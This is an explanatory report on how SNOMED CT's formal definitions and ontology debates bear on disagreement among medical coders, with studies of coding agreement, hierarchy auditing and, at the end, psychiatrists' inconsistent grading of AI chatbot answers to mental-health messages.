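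### A definition of bacterial pneumonia

An author who defines bacterial pneumonia can start from the broad concept "disease" and narrow it with conditions. The disease affects lung tissue, the tissue shows an inflammatory change, bacteria are the cause, and the process is an infection. Nictiz's *bacteriële pneumonie (aandoening)*, an entry in the Dutch browser, lists these four conditions and gives the concept's status as "defined". In the form that Ceusters and Pengput (2023) use in *Axiomatizing SNOMED CT Disorders* for a cancer of the bile ducts, the definition looks roughly like this:

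```
bacterial pneumonia  ≡  disease, with a group of
    finding site           : some lung tissue
    associated morphology  : some inflammatory change
    causative agent        : some bacteria
    pathological process   : some infectious process
```

The sign ≡ means that the two sides cover exactly the same cases. The group shows which conditions belong together. Without it, software could not match each tissue change to its site when a disease had two of each.

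Authors need medical judgment to choose the conditions that define a concept. SNOMED International's *Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Definitions* calls a condition necessary if it is always true of the concept, and a set of conditions sufficient if it distinguishes the concept and its subtypes from everything else. In most pneumonias, for example, the air spaces of the lung fill up and become solid (consolidation). But *Pneumonia vs. Pneumonitis*, part of SNOMED International's January 2026 editorial guide, notes that atypical pneumonias may lack this feature. The general definition of pneumonia requires only inflammation, because requiring consolidation as well would exclude real cases.

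A program called a reasoner then compares the definitions and works out the hierarchy. Find-A-Code's *Bacterial lower respiratory infection* lists three conditions for that concept: bacteria as the agent, an infectious process, and a site in the lower respiratory tract. If these conditions are sufficient, the reasoner places bacterial pneumonia under it, because bacterial pneumonia has the same agent and process, and lung tissue is part of the lower respiratory tract. The reasoner does not place bacterial lower respiratory infection under bacterial pneumonia, because acute bacterial bronchitis also meets the three conditions without affecting the lung tissue.

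The reasoner can use the same comparison to classify an expression that a coder has built. If a coder takes "pneumonia" and adds "causative agent = bacteria", the reasoner replaces "pneumonia" with the conditions that define it (inflamed lung tissue and an infectious process) and adds the bacteria. The result has the same four conditions as the ready-made concept, so the two are equivalent. If the coder enters *Streptococcus pneumoniae* instead of bacteria, the result is a subtype, because that species is a kind of bacterium.

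These inferences depend on authors updating related definitions together. Find-A-Code's entry for *Pneumococcal pneumonia 233607000* gives the site as the lung in general, which is broader than lung tissue. If authors narrowed the site for bacterial pneumonia to lung tissue but left this definition alone, the reasoner could no longer infer from the two definitions that pneumococcal pneumonia is bacterial.

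Reasoning can also add information that the coder left out. SNOMED International gives the example of an ulcer in the front wall of the upper stomach. If a coder's expression for it doesn't mention the stomach lining, a search for diseases of the lining would miss it. But all gastric ulcers occur in the lining, and once the ontology includes this as a necessary condition of "gastric ulcer", the coder's expression inherits it and the search finds the ulcer.

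### Concepts without a full definition

"Ex-smoker" has no such definition. It is a primitive concept, and its axioms include no minimum time since the person stopped smoking. If a patient gave up cigarettes last Tuesday, one clinician might choose "ex-smoker" and another might choose "smoker".

A more specific concept does not help the software much. HealthAssure's *Ex-smoker for more than 1 year*, based on the May 2026 release, lists that concept as primitive too. The time limit is in the concept's name, which a person can read but a reasoner cannot use. OpenCodelists' *Code for ex-smoker*, an NHS list, has separate codes for "date ceased smoking" and "time since stopped smoking". A record could therefore include a quit date in 2019, and the reasoner would still not infer that the patient stopped more than a year ago.

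Users can add their own rule. CSIRO's *Smoking Quit Status*, a set of answers for Australian health checks, groups people who have quit by whether they did so more or less than 12 months ago. This makes the answers on that form more comparable, but it doesn't change what a clinician elsewhere means by "ex-smoker".

IHTSDO's *What does it mean if a concept is fully-defined or primitive* (2015), a support page from the body now called SNOMED International, explains that a concept is primitive only because the relationships supplied so far are not sufficient to define it. Authors could supply more, but Ceusters and Pengput found that only 36.5% of the 358,723 active concepts in the November 2022 release were fully defined. For the rest, software can place other concepts underneath only if an author has explicitly put them there.

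### Two readings of the same axioms

Even a full definition can leave two doctors in disagreement. Suppose the definition of bacterial pneumonia is "inflamed lung and bacterial infection of the lung". Ana has obvious inflammation and a bacterial infection. Ben has the same infection, but only a faint shadow on his scan, which some doctors would call inflammation and others wouldn't. Carl has obvious inflammation caused by a virus.

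| Concept | Patients, according to doctor 1 | Patients, according to doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflamed lung | Ana, Ben, Carl | Ana, Carl |
| Bacterial infection of the lung | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Bacterial pneumonia | Ana, Ben | Ana |

In both columns, the last row lists exactly the patients who appear in both rows above it, so both doctors satisfy the axiom. The axiom does exclude some answers. Neither doctor could say that Carl has bacterial pneumonia, and doctor 1 could not say that Ben has the inflammation and the infection but not the disease. But the axiom can't settle whether Ben has the disease, because the doctors' disagreement about "inflamed" carries over into every concept defined with that word.

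Authors could also define "inflamed", perhaps by swelling and the presence of immune cells, but the doctors might then disagree about how much swelling is enough. Definitions have to end in undefined terms or become circular. In SNOMED CT they end fairly soon. Ceusters and Pengput point out that the concepts at the top of the main hierarchies have no formal definition, and neither do attributes such as "finding site". If someone replaced every name in the vocabulary with a nonsense word, the reasoner would produce exactly the same hierarchy. People connect these undefined terms to patients through labels, written guidance, examples and training. In *Alternatives to Realist Consensus in Bio-Ontologies*, the philosophers and biologists Sterner, Witteveen and Franz also point out that neither the axioms nor the syntax of a computer ontology determines how to interpret its terms.

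Specialists disagree about how to interpret SNOMED CT codes. A surgeon would probably take "cholangiocarcinoma of biliary tract" to mean a tumour in the bile ducts, but Stefan Schulz and others have proposed that it should mean *having* such a tumour, which is a state of the patient. The existing axioms allow both readings. Ceusters and Pengput, who oppose the proposal, concede that the difference does not matter to the surgeon. It matters for software that checks records for contradictions, because only the tumour is something a surgeon can cut out and weigh.

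Some of this looseness comes from the restricted logic. SNOMED CT cannot express negation in its definitions, so the concept for a left arm missing from birth has the left arm as its "finding site", although the patient has no left arm. The same attribute links atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, to both the atrium, which quivers, and the heart's electrical wiring, where the underlying fault lies. Ceusters and Pengput can separate these two roles in a richer logic, though such a logic would still not settle Ben's diagnosis. Schulz, Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues (2008), in *SNOMED reaching its adolescence*, regard some unintended interpretations as unavoidable, because reasoning over the whole vocabulary in a logic rich enough to exclude them would take too long.

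Many clinicians also never see the axioms. Ceusters and Pengput note that current record systems often show only a list of names to pick from. A doctor who treats "pneumonia" and "pneumonitis" as interchangeable, as many do, may not know that SNOMED CT reserves "pneumonia" for infections. The reasoner will then draw valid inferences from a code the doctor did not mean.

### What a code stands for

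Since the axioms leave the basic terms open, the designers of medical vocabularies have also argued about what those terms refer to. James Cimino, a specialist in medical computing, gave an influential answer in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998). He wanted vocabularies to consist of concepts, each "an embodiment of a particular meaning". Every term should have exactly one meaning, and no two terms should share a meaning. "Diabetes" fails because it has no useful medical meaning without "mellitus" or "insipidus". "MI" fails because it could mean myocardial infarction (a heart attack), mitral insufficiency or medical informatics.

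A concept's meaning should also be permanent. Doctors once diagnosed "non-A-non-B hepatitis", which most people would now take to mean hepatitis C. Cimino warns against renaming the old code "hepatitis C", because nobody can infer that a patient who received the diagnosis in 1980 had that disease.

Cimino discusses Marsden Blois's argument that clinical concepts are less exact than those of physics. A proton has a precise definition, but doctors recognise heart attacks partly by features such as chest pain, which some patients lack. Cimino replies that "myocardial infarction" still has one meaning, a particular disease process in a particular part of the body, and that a broad concept is not ambiguous just because it includes narrower ones. This is a good answer about what the term means, but doctors still have to decide which patients have had that disease process.

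The philosopher Barry Smith thought the word "concept" was the problem. In *From Concepts to Clinical Reality*, Smith (2006) argues that vocabulary designers mix four uses of it: a term with a regulated meaning, an idea in someone's mind, a unit of knowledge, and a kind of thing in the world. One meaning can be narrower than another, but a meaning cannot cause a disease or be located in a lung. So when Cimino links pneumococcal pneumonia to a bacterium with "caused by", he must be talking about the disease and the bacterium, not the meanings of their names.

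Smith wants codes to refer to types of things that exist independently of what anyone thinks about them. A vocabulary's designers would then have to specify what about a patient makes a code correct. He cites early versions of the UMLS, which assigned one identifier to both aspirin and Aspergum, a chewable form of aspirin. Many doctors would not treat the two products as interchangeable in a prescription, though grouping their names may have seemed reasonable.

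Basic Formal Ontology, which Smith helped to develop, puts this approach into practice. It is a small set of very general categories, which other ontologies extend. Its main division is between things that persist through time, such as a tumour, and things that unfold in time, such as the tumour's growth. The Ontology for General Medical Science (OGMS) builds on it by distinguishing three things that SNOMED CT tends to merge:

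| OGMS category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder | An abnormal physical part of the body | The fault in the heart's wiring |
| Disease | A disposition to undergo harmful processes because of a disorder | The tendency to fibrillate |
| Disease course | All the processes through which the disease shows itself | The episodes of fibrillation |

These distinctions could prevent some confusions, such as confusing a tumour with having a tumour. But they separate categories, so two doctors who both place bacterial pneumonia in the right category can still disagree about whether Ben has it.

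### Suspicions and absences

Medical records describe what exists, but they also contain doctors' suspicions, family histories and findings of absence. Cimino lists "rule out myocardial infarction", "history of myocardial infarction" and "no myocardial infarction" as contexts that change what the same concept implies about a patient.

In *New Desiderata for Biomedical Terminologies*, Smith argues that no type of thing in the world corresponds to ICD entries such as "probable suicide" or "possible tubo-ovarian abscess". He calls such terms disguised sentences about how people came to know something. The word "probable" describes the evidence, since the death itself either was or wasn't a suicide.

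The obvious reply is that hospitals need those sentences. A doctor who could record only confirmed ulcers could not give a suspected ulcer as the reason for ordering tests. Cimino's response to Smith, *In defense of the Desiderata*, argues that vocabularies must include both concepts and types of things in reality.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Smith's argument allows doctors to record suspicions as long as the vocabulary keeps a suspicion separate from the disease suspected. If "suspected ulcer" were a kind of ulcer, software would count every suspected case as a real one. Schulz and colleagues therefore recommended separating SNOMED CT's descriptions of diseases from its descriptions of what doctors know about them. They pointed out that newly diagnosed diabetes is not a different type of diabetes, and that a tumour is benign or malignant whether or not anyone knows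 which.

SNOMED CT already does some of this. HealthAssure's *Not a passive smoker* shows a fully defined concept that combines the finding "passive smoker" with the context "known absent". A reasoner can therefore infer that the patient is not a passive smoker, even though the logic has no general way to express "not". Such contexts give a doctor's judgment a structure but don't standardise it, because the axioms don't specify how much evidence makes a finding "known absent" or "suspected".

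SNOMED International's position is between Cimino's and Smith's. Its *Medical Vocabularies*, another part of the 2026 guide, adopts Cimino's requirements one by one but discourages using the word "concept" for codes or their meanings. SNOMED International's other documentation still uses the word constantly.

Critics doubt that the philosophical dispute can improve a vocabulary. Lord and Stevens (2010), in *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology*, point out that both sides accept a world independent of our minds but disagree about whether the categories that divide it up are also independent. An author deciding where pneumonia ends cannot look up which side is right. Sterner and colleagues describe a similar criticism by Gary Merrill, who argued that Smith and his colleague Werner Ceusters had no practical test for whether a category was real.

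### Signs and symptoms

"Sign" and "symptom" are a good test of whether an ontology can settle a meaning. Doctors agree that the two differ in an important way, but disagree about how. Cox, Ray and colleagues, in *Defining ‘sign’ and ‘symptom’*, collected definitions from medical textbooks, dictionaries and ontologies. One textbook listed jaundice (yellow skin) as a symptom, and another listed it as a sign. Existing ontologies did not resolve the disagreement. Of 13 that had their own entry for "symptom", only six defined it, and two of those shared a definition.

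Cox and colleagues found three criteria in the medical definitions. They give different answers for some ordinary cases:

| Criterion | Jaundice that the patient noticed and the doctor then saw | A child's rash that a parent reports | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a clinician or anyone else reported it | Both | Symptom | Symptom |
| Whether the clinician or the patient reported it | Both | Neither | Symptom |
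| Whether anyone but the patient could observe it | Sign | Sign | Symptom |

The last criterion has the advantage that nothing can be both a sign and a symptom. Cox and colleagues reject it partly because brain imaging may one day let other people observe pain, which would mean that pain had been a sign all along. It also doesn't reflect why doctors wanted the distinction, which is that they generally trust a professional's observation more than a patient's report. Cox and colleagues reject the second criterion because it would mean a parent could never report a child's symptoms, and they choose the first.

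They define a clinical symptom of a disease as a finding that a patient, relative or other non-professional reports and that a clinician thinks may be significant for that disease. A clinician must also think a clinical sign may be significant for the disease, but a sign is observed by a clinician or reported by another medical professional. Jaundice can therefore give rise to two findings, a symptom that the patient reports and a sign that the doctor observes, but no single finding is both.

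Cox and colleagues follow Smith's approach but conclude that signs and symptoms are not natural kinds of thing. A rash is part of the body, a raised temperature is a quality and a tremor is a process. They therefore treat "sign of" and "symptom of" as relations between a finding and an illness. This supports the reply to Smith, because even an ontology meant to describe reality needed terms that depend on who reported something and what a doctor thought of it.

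The definition is clear enough to apply consistently in most cases, but it has some odd results. High blood pressure is a sign if a nurse measures it and a symptom if the patient reports the same reading from a monitor at home. Cox and colleagues also don't specify which jobs count as medical. They acknowledge that an ontology sometimes has to prescribe a new, more precise use of a word, and they suggest the names "clinical sign" and "clinical symptom" partly to reduce resistance from people used to the old use. As with some of the coding rules, doctors who adopted the definition would agree more often even if they had not shared a meaning before.

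### Working without a consensus

Smith and Ceusters want vocabularies to rest on a shared view of what exists. Sterner and colleagues argue that this is only one possible foundation. Specialists can also agree on what makes a good definition for their own purposes. An ontology of insect anatomy, for example, defined body parts by position and structure because claims about shared evolutionary origins changed too often. People can also agree only on how to use names and leave the meanings unsettled.

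Biologists who classify species have long used this last method. They attach each species name to a type specimen, usually a preserved plant or animal. Two biologists can disagree about which other organisms belong to the species, but the name always applies to the species that includes that specimen. They can therefore tell whether they are drawing different boundaries around the same species or talking about different ones.

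Bird taxonomists disagree a great deal about which birds a name covers. Sterner and colleagues cite an analysis of 151 classifications of birds published between 1886 and 2014. Of 19,260 combinations of a name and a meaning, only 11 were consistent across all the authorities. A database that matched records by name alone would often mix different groups of birds. To avoid this, specialists compare what each author's category includes and record whether it is the same as another author's, contains it, falls within it, overlaps with it or has nothing in common with it. Software can then translate between the classifications without anyone having to decide which is right.

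Medical vocabularies could borrow some of this approach. If one clinic counted everyone who had stopped smoking as an ex-smoker, and another counted only those who had stopped for at least a year, the second group would fall within the first. A researcher could combine their records at the broader level without making either clinic change its definition. The drawback is that specialists have to compare the categories and keep the comparisons up to date. Sterner and colleagues accept that a single classification takes less work where it suits everyone.

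The method also requires people to know what their own categories include. The two clinics can state their rules, so someone can compare them. Two doctors who disagree about whether bleeding is "slight" may have no rule to state and no preserved specimen to compare the bleeding with. They could agree on example cases, but they would still have to judge how closely a new patient resembled those cases.

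## Tests of whether formal definitions resolve disagreement

Coders sometimes choose different codes for the same meaning, and formal definitions should resolve this kind of disagreement. If a reasoner can show that two codings are equivalent, researchers can combine the records without recoding them. Several groups have tried this on codes that trained people had already chosen.

### Translating codes into a common form

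In *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts* (2008), Andrews, Patrick and colleagues went back to the three companies' codes for 319 research questions. They edited the data so their software could read it, then converted every coding into a normal form, which replaces each concept with the conditions in its definition. Two codings with the same logical content should then come out the same. They compared each pair of companies on every question, for a total of 957 comparisons.

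The two most similar companies had equivalent codings for 33% of the questions. The codings were related in about half of the comparisons, mostly because one was broader than the other. The software found no logical connection in the rest, which number about 480 if the related half includes the equivalent codings and fewer if it doesn't.

A broader code and a narrower one can still be used together in some searches. If one company codes "pneumonia" and another codes "bacterial pneumonia", a search for pneumonia finds both, but a search for bacterial pneumonia finds only the second. Andrews and colleagues concluded that computing equivalence "still failed to yield acceptably comparable data" and suggested clearer and perhaps simpler rules for using SNOMED CT.

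Some of the unconnected codings probably came from different readings of the question. In SNOMED CT, a history of a disease is not a kind of that disease, so a reasoner would not place "history of seizure" under "seizure". This is correct because a patient who had seizures in the past may not be having them now.

But reasoners can also fail to match codings that a doctor would consider identical. Cornet, Nyström and Karlsson, in *User-Directed Coordination in SNOMED CT*, describe an attempt to code "acute infective gastroenteritis due to Norwalk virus", an illness better known as norovirus. SNOMED CT had no ready-made concept for it in 2012, but coders could build one in at least three ways:

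| Starting concept | Added by the coder | Type of disease in the normal form | Tissue change in the normal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral gastroenteritis due to Norwalk-like agents | Sudden onset or short duration | Infective food poisoning | Inflammation |
| Acute infective gastroenteritis | Caused by norovirus | Disease | Acute inflammation |
| Both concepts | Nothing | Infective food poisoning | Acute inflammation |

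When two coders mean the same illness, one might start from the viral concept and the other from the acute one. Each normal form would then have a detail that the other lacks, so the reasoner would not classify either coding as equivalent to or broader than the other. A coder who combined both concepts would produce a narrower coding than either.

Cornet and colleagues describe a rule that could partly fix this. If an illness has a sudden onset and involves inflammation, software can change "inflammation" to "acute inflammation". The viral coding would then match the combined one. The coding that starts from "acute infective gastroenteritis" would still lack "food poisoning", and a coder who doesn't think of norovirus as food poisoning would have no reason to add it.

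### Accepting linked codes

A more lenient test gives credit for codes that the ontology connects, even if they are not equivalent. Schulz applied this test to the ASSESS CT passages. He compared the annotators' codes with the experts' reference codes, then expanded the reference in two steps. The first step added concepts linked by an attribute. For example, the disease "malignant lymphoma" has the lymphoma tissue as its "associated morphology", so the expanded reference included both. The second step added concepts linked directly by an "is a" relationship.

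| Reference codes | F-measure, English | F-measure, Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' codes only | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| With concepts linked by an attribute | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| With concepts linked by "is a" as well | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Schulz called the improvement minimal. The ontology lacked some links that the test needed. It linked a finding about heart rate to heart rate itself, but did not link "blood pressure taking" to "blood pressure" or "increased size" to "increased".

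The scoring may also have understated the benefit. If the F-measure counted as a miss every added code that the annotator had not used, an annotator who chose only the code for the lymphoma disease would have scored 1 before the expansion and 0.67 after it. Schulz does not specify in his slides how he scored the added codes. Even so, if many of the disagreements had been between closely linked codes, the score would probably have changed by more than 0.01.

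### Why reasoning did not help

Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues examined the English disagreements one by one and found none that logical reasoning could resolve. A reasoner could connect the two lymphoma codes but could not show that they were equivalent, because a disease is not the same as the tissue it affects.

In other cases the ontology had too little information. For "diabetes monitoring", one annotator chose the single concept "diabetic monitoring", while the other listed "diabetes mellitus" and "monitoring". A doctor can see that these match, but "diabetic monitoring" was a primitive concept with no link to diabetes mellitus, so the reasoner could not connect it to diabetes. Similarly, "skeletal muscle normal" had no link to "normal". Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues recommended full definitions wherever possible, and written explanations of the intended meaning for the rest.

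Rodrigues, Schulz and Rector, in *Scrutinizing the axiomatic basis of SNOMED CT*, took SNOMED CT concepts whose names matched categories in a draft of ICD-11 and checked whether their axioms also captured the categories' meaning. The axioms were inadequate for 138 of 364 circulatory disease categories (38%) and 150 of 424 digestive disease categories (35%). When only one concept matched a category by name, that concept was primitive in 84–91% of cases where the axioms were inadequate, compared with 21–23% of cases where they were adequate.

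The axioms for "constrictive pericarditis", for example, had nothing to represent "constrictive". Those for "essential hypertension" did not express that the high blood pressure has no known underlying cause, although SNOMED CT already had the value "spontaneous", which authors could have used. These counts also depend on human judgment. One master's student assessed each chapter, under the same senior expert, and a different pair of assessors might have reached different counts.

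Better formal definitions would help when coders agree on what the text means but use different codes for it. They would not help with "MVT", which could be read as a multivitamin or as three cancer drugs, because the definitions should keep those meanings distinct. Only 22 of the 247 recorded causes of disagreement (about 9%) were ontology issues. Formal definitions might also resolve some of the mistakes that the researchers attributed to annotators, such as using three codes for a urine drug test, but most of the other causes involved care, knowledge or missing rules.

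### Tests without post-coordination

ASSESS CT was not an entirely fair test of the logic, because it excluded post-coordination to keep the comparison with other vocabularies even. The annotator who listed "smoker" and "in the past" for a former smoker could not specify that the second code applied to the first. A reasoner therefore could not have matched the list to "ex-smoker", even if that concept had been fully defined.

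Schulz's team had begun to turn such lists into proper expressions. One list contained "24 hour electrocardiogram" and "cardiac arrhythmia". SNOMED CT links a procedure to a finding with the attribute "has focus" in 748 examples, so software could guess that the arrhythmia was the focus of the test. The method has trouble with codes that could fit together in more than one way, and in 2016 Schulz still called it speculative.

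The objection applies less to Andrews and colleagues' study, because the companies were free to use post-coordination and most of their codings still differed. Post-coordination also gives coders new ways to disagree. Cornet and colleagues counted 16 types of attribute that coders could add to a clinical finding and 23 that they could add to a procedure. Many of the possible values made no sense for a given concept, and the grammar's rules allowed combinations such as a fractured lip.

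Cornet and colleagues wanted software to check each expression as the user builds it and point out any existing concept with the same meaning. This could remove some accidental differences, but its success would depend on the quality of the definitions, and a coder would still have to know which details the text supports.

In 2025, Del-Pinto and colleagues also left post-coordination out of their comparison of rheumatologists' codes. They noted that most automated coding systems omit it too, and called for guidelines to help people and software use it.

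### Finding errors in the hierarchy

Formal structure has been more useful for checking the vocabulary itself. In *Large-scale, Exhaustive Lattice-based Structural Auditing of SNOMED CT* (2010), Zhang and Bodenreider used a program to find pairs of concepts with more than one closest common ancestor. For example, "tissue specimen from breast" and "tissue specimen from heart" are both tissue specimens and both specimens from the trunk, but SNOMED CT had no concept for "tissue specimen from trunk" to join the two branches. The program found over 544,000 such pairs among more than 356 million candidates.

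No team of editors could have checked that many pairs by hand, but the program could not identify which ones were errors. "Tissue specimen from trunk" is a valid concept, but it may be useless.

Programs can also look for concepts with similar names but different definitions. Agrawal (2018), in *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*, assessed 50 randomly chosen sets of similarly named procedures and found at least one inconsistent concept in 58% of them. Cornet and colleagues found that SNOMED CT classed a certain swelling of the retina as diabetic in the right eye but not in the left.

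Many of these errors can be fixed. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, collected 812 missing "is a" links that programs had suggested and experts had confirmed in releases from 2015 to 2022. By September 2023, SNOMED CT included 368 of them. Many more links are probably still missing. One of the programs had suggested 3,228, and a doctor confirmed 89 of 100 chosen at random, which implies that nearly 2,900 of the suggestions were correct.

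### Finding patients under a broader heading

A missing link between concepts in SNOMED CT can greatly reduce the number of patients a search finds. Hao and colleagues searched the records of about seven million American patients for "arthritis of knee" and found 47,552. The search missed everyone recorded only under "osteoarthritis of knee", because SNOMED CT did not class that as a kind of knee arthritis. It found only 7% of the 660,907 patients it would have found with the link in place. Other missing links had little effect. Without the link for infected blisters on the trunk, a search for blisters caused by injury found 29,808 patients instead of 29,885.

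Where the links are sound, the hierarchy groups patients well. Elkheder, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and colleagues (2022), in *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT*, tried to replace hand-compiled lists of codes for 276 diseases. For 257 of them, a single concept and the concepts linked to it could express what the list was for. They then compared the patients each method found in a sample of 500,000 from British general practices. The F-measure was above 0.9 for 135 of the diseases, and above 0.93 for diabetes, asthma and heart failure, which they studied in more detail.

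Following more of the ontology's links did not always improve the search. For diabetes, adding concepts connected by "has focus" brought in 2,051 more patients, but 1,820 of them came from the code for diabetes screening, and some of those had presumably been found healthy. The link is logically correct, since the screening is for diabetes, but a patient who is screened doesn't necessarily have the disease.

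Grouping related codes in a hierarchy can make some disagreements harmless. If one doctor records "acute heart failure" and another records "diastolic heart failure" for the same patient, a search for heart failure will find the patient either way. But if one records only breathlessness, the hierarchy can't recover the diagnosis from that code. Elkheder and colleagues compared two ways of searching the same codes, so a wrong code would usually have caused errors in both.

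### Distance in the hierarchy and clinicians' verdicts

The hierarchy also provides a measure of near misses, which Del-Pinto and colleagues compared with their panel's verdicts on the rheumatologists' and the program's codes. The table shows how many steps the codes with each verdict were from the panel's own:

| Panel's verdict | Exact match | Up to 1 step | Over 1, up to 2 | Over 2, up to 3 | Over 3 |
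|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 86% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Acceptable | 0% | 43% | 17% | 9% | 31% |
| Not acceptable | 0% | 20% | 33% | 7% | 40% |

Del-Pinto and colleagues concluded that distance could be an easy way to estimate overall quality. But much of the relationship comes from exact matches, and the panel was unlikely to reject codes identical to its own. Distance is less informative for the codes that differed. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that the panel rejected about one in ten of the differing code sets within one step and about one in five of those more than three steps away, so most of the distant ones were still good or acceptable. The rejected group was also very small, since its percentages correspond to 3, 5, 1 and 6 out of 15 code sets.

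A single step can matter a lot if it removes a detail the doctor needs, and a count of steps doesn't show this. For the line "mild colitis", the panel rejected one rheumatologist's code, "disorder of colon", but rated the program's code, "colitis", as good. "Colitis" omits only the severity, but "disorder of colon" omits the inflammation, which defines the diagnosis.

### Consistency from software

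Software could reduce disagreement without settling what any term means, because a hospital can use the same program for every record. Del-Pinto and colleagues tested a program that relies on a large collection of phrases clinicians use, each mapped to SNOMED CT. It matched the panel's codes exactly on 62% of lines, compared with 78% for the rheumatologists. One line described a heart attack and a blocked vessel labelled "RAD", and the program added a code for reactive airway disease, a lung condition. A hospital that relied on the program could repeat this mistake in every similar record, and its codes would still look consistent.

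Language models can also adapt to local habits, as in the experiment by Shing and colleagues, but telling a model what certain coders tend to record does not define the diseases more fully. Researchers could test fuller definitions directly by having separate groups code the same text with and without them.

### Whether the codes communicate

In *What's a "disease"?* (2015), Alan Rector, a specialist in medical computing, argues that people mostly use medical ontologies to communicate, whether between computers, between a person and a computer, or between two people through a computer. He thinks developers should therefore test whether the information gets through. He sees agreement between coders as only a stand-in for this, since two coders may agree on a code that does not convey what either of them intended.

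Rector's example is "subdural hematoma", a collection of blood under the covering of the brain or spinal cord. Nearly all cases are inside the skull, so doctors use the unqualified name for those and add "spinal" for the rare exceptions. An ontology can correctly use the unqualified name for a broad concept that includes both. But a doctor who reads that name will assume the blood is in the skull, and a mistake about this could be fatal. Rector would give the broad concept a name that mentions both places.

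He proposes testing retrieval by checking whether a search finds all the entries a clinician would expect and no others. He would also test how easily people with different levels of experience can write the search correctly. The studies by Hao and colleagues and by Elkheder and colleagues cover part of this, but they start from codes already in the record.

A full test would follow the information from one person to another and assess what the second person did with it. For example, researchers could give a doctor only the codes for a patient, ask what treatment the patient needs, and compare the answer with that of a doctor who had read the original letter. As of 2015, Rector knew of no large-scale test of this kind for any major ontology or coding system.

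Del-Pinto and colleagues' panel came closer to this than a simple count of matching codes, because its members judged whether each code captured the meaning of the line. But they could see the line, so when they accepted "tenosynovitis" for an inflammation around a particular tendon, they knew which tendon it was, and a doctor who saw only the code would not.

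## Clinicians who graded AI answers

Clinicians who grade AI answers usually pick one of a few scores or decide whether an answer meets a written criterion. In 2026, two groups of researchers examined how well clinicians agree on these judgments. Both found a lot of disagreement. One group traced it to stable differences between raters, but the other found almost no such differences.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

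In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) started with invented messages from people with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. In one, a heavy drinker mentions only that an after-work routine has become more elaborate. In a more open version, the user says their wife keeps asking about alcoholism. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages.

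Three psychiatrists graded all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. The rubric described each score in words, and 5 was always the best. Before grading, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rubric and discussing practice ratings.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Alpha | Mean score, raters A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 / 3.54 / 2.13 |
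| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 / 3.96 / 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 / 3.94 / 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 / 3.78 / 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 / 3.65 / 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 / 3.76 / 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 / 3.73 / 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 / 3.72 / 3.54 |

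Every correlation is below 0.40, Jafari and colleagues' threshold for "fair" agreement. The correlations are probably low partly because there was little variation between answers for the psychiatrists to agree about. All three thought that most answers carried little risk of harm.

The disagreements look smaller when measured in points. On average, a psychiatrist's score was about 0.52 points from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores. For scores of 4, 4 and 5, the average distance is 0.44, so a typical disagreement was slightly larger than if two psychiatrists had agreed and the third had differed by one point.

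### What a negative alpha means

Alpha is negative when raters' scores for the same answer differ more than scores drawn at random from the whole set. Jafari and colleagues interpret the −0.203 for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when raters rank the answers in the same order.

For example, imagine that one rater gives the weaker half of the answers a 4 and the stronger half a 5, while a colleague gives the same halves a 2 and a 3. They never choose the same score, so the observed disagreement is 1. Two scores drawn at random match a quarter of the time, so the expected disagreement is about 0.75:

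$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{0.75} \approx -0.33$$

The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement would still be positive, at about 0.11, because both raters give the better answers higher scores.

The published correlation for boundaries is also positive, so the psychiatrists' rankings agreed slightly, and the negative alpha came from their different standards. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

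Stable differences in these standards accounted for a large part of the disagreement, but not all of it. If each psychiatrist had given every answer their own average score for boundaries, the average distance from the mean would have been 0.69 points; the actual distance was about 0.77. Across all eight factors, the same calculation gives about 0.33 points, compared with the actual 0.52.

### Why the psychiatrists disagreed

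Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the grading. Rater A said the first question was always whether an answer could hurt someone. Rater B worried more about answers that were safe but so cold that the user would close the chat and not try again. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI system usually can't know.

The interviews explain the scores for boundaries well. Rater C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

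The rubric allowed both readings. A score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 meant a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where appropriate. An answer with no disclaimer that recommended a doctor and did not overstep fits neither description. Each psychiatrist resolved this ambiguity consistently, but in different ways, so they disagreed systematically.

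Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have helped. They argue that agreement would require one psychiatrist to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy, and that long discussions might produce conformity instead of independent judgment. Rater B also said that there is no objective test for a good response.

This is a good argument about empathy, but the rubric could have settled much of the dispute about boundaries with a rule capping the score at 2 for any answer that didn't explicitly remind the user they were talking to an AI. Rater A could have followed that rule, as coders follow theirs, while thinking the reminder unnecessary.

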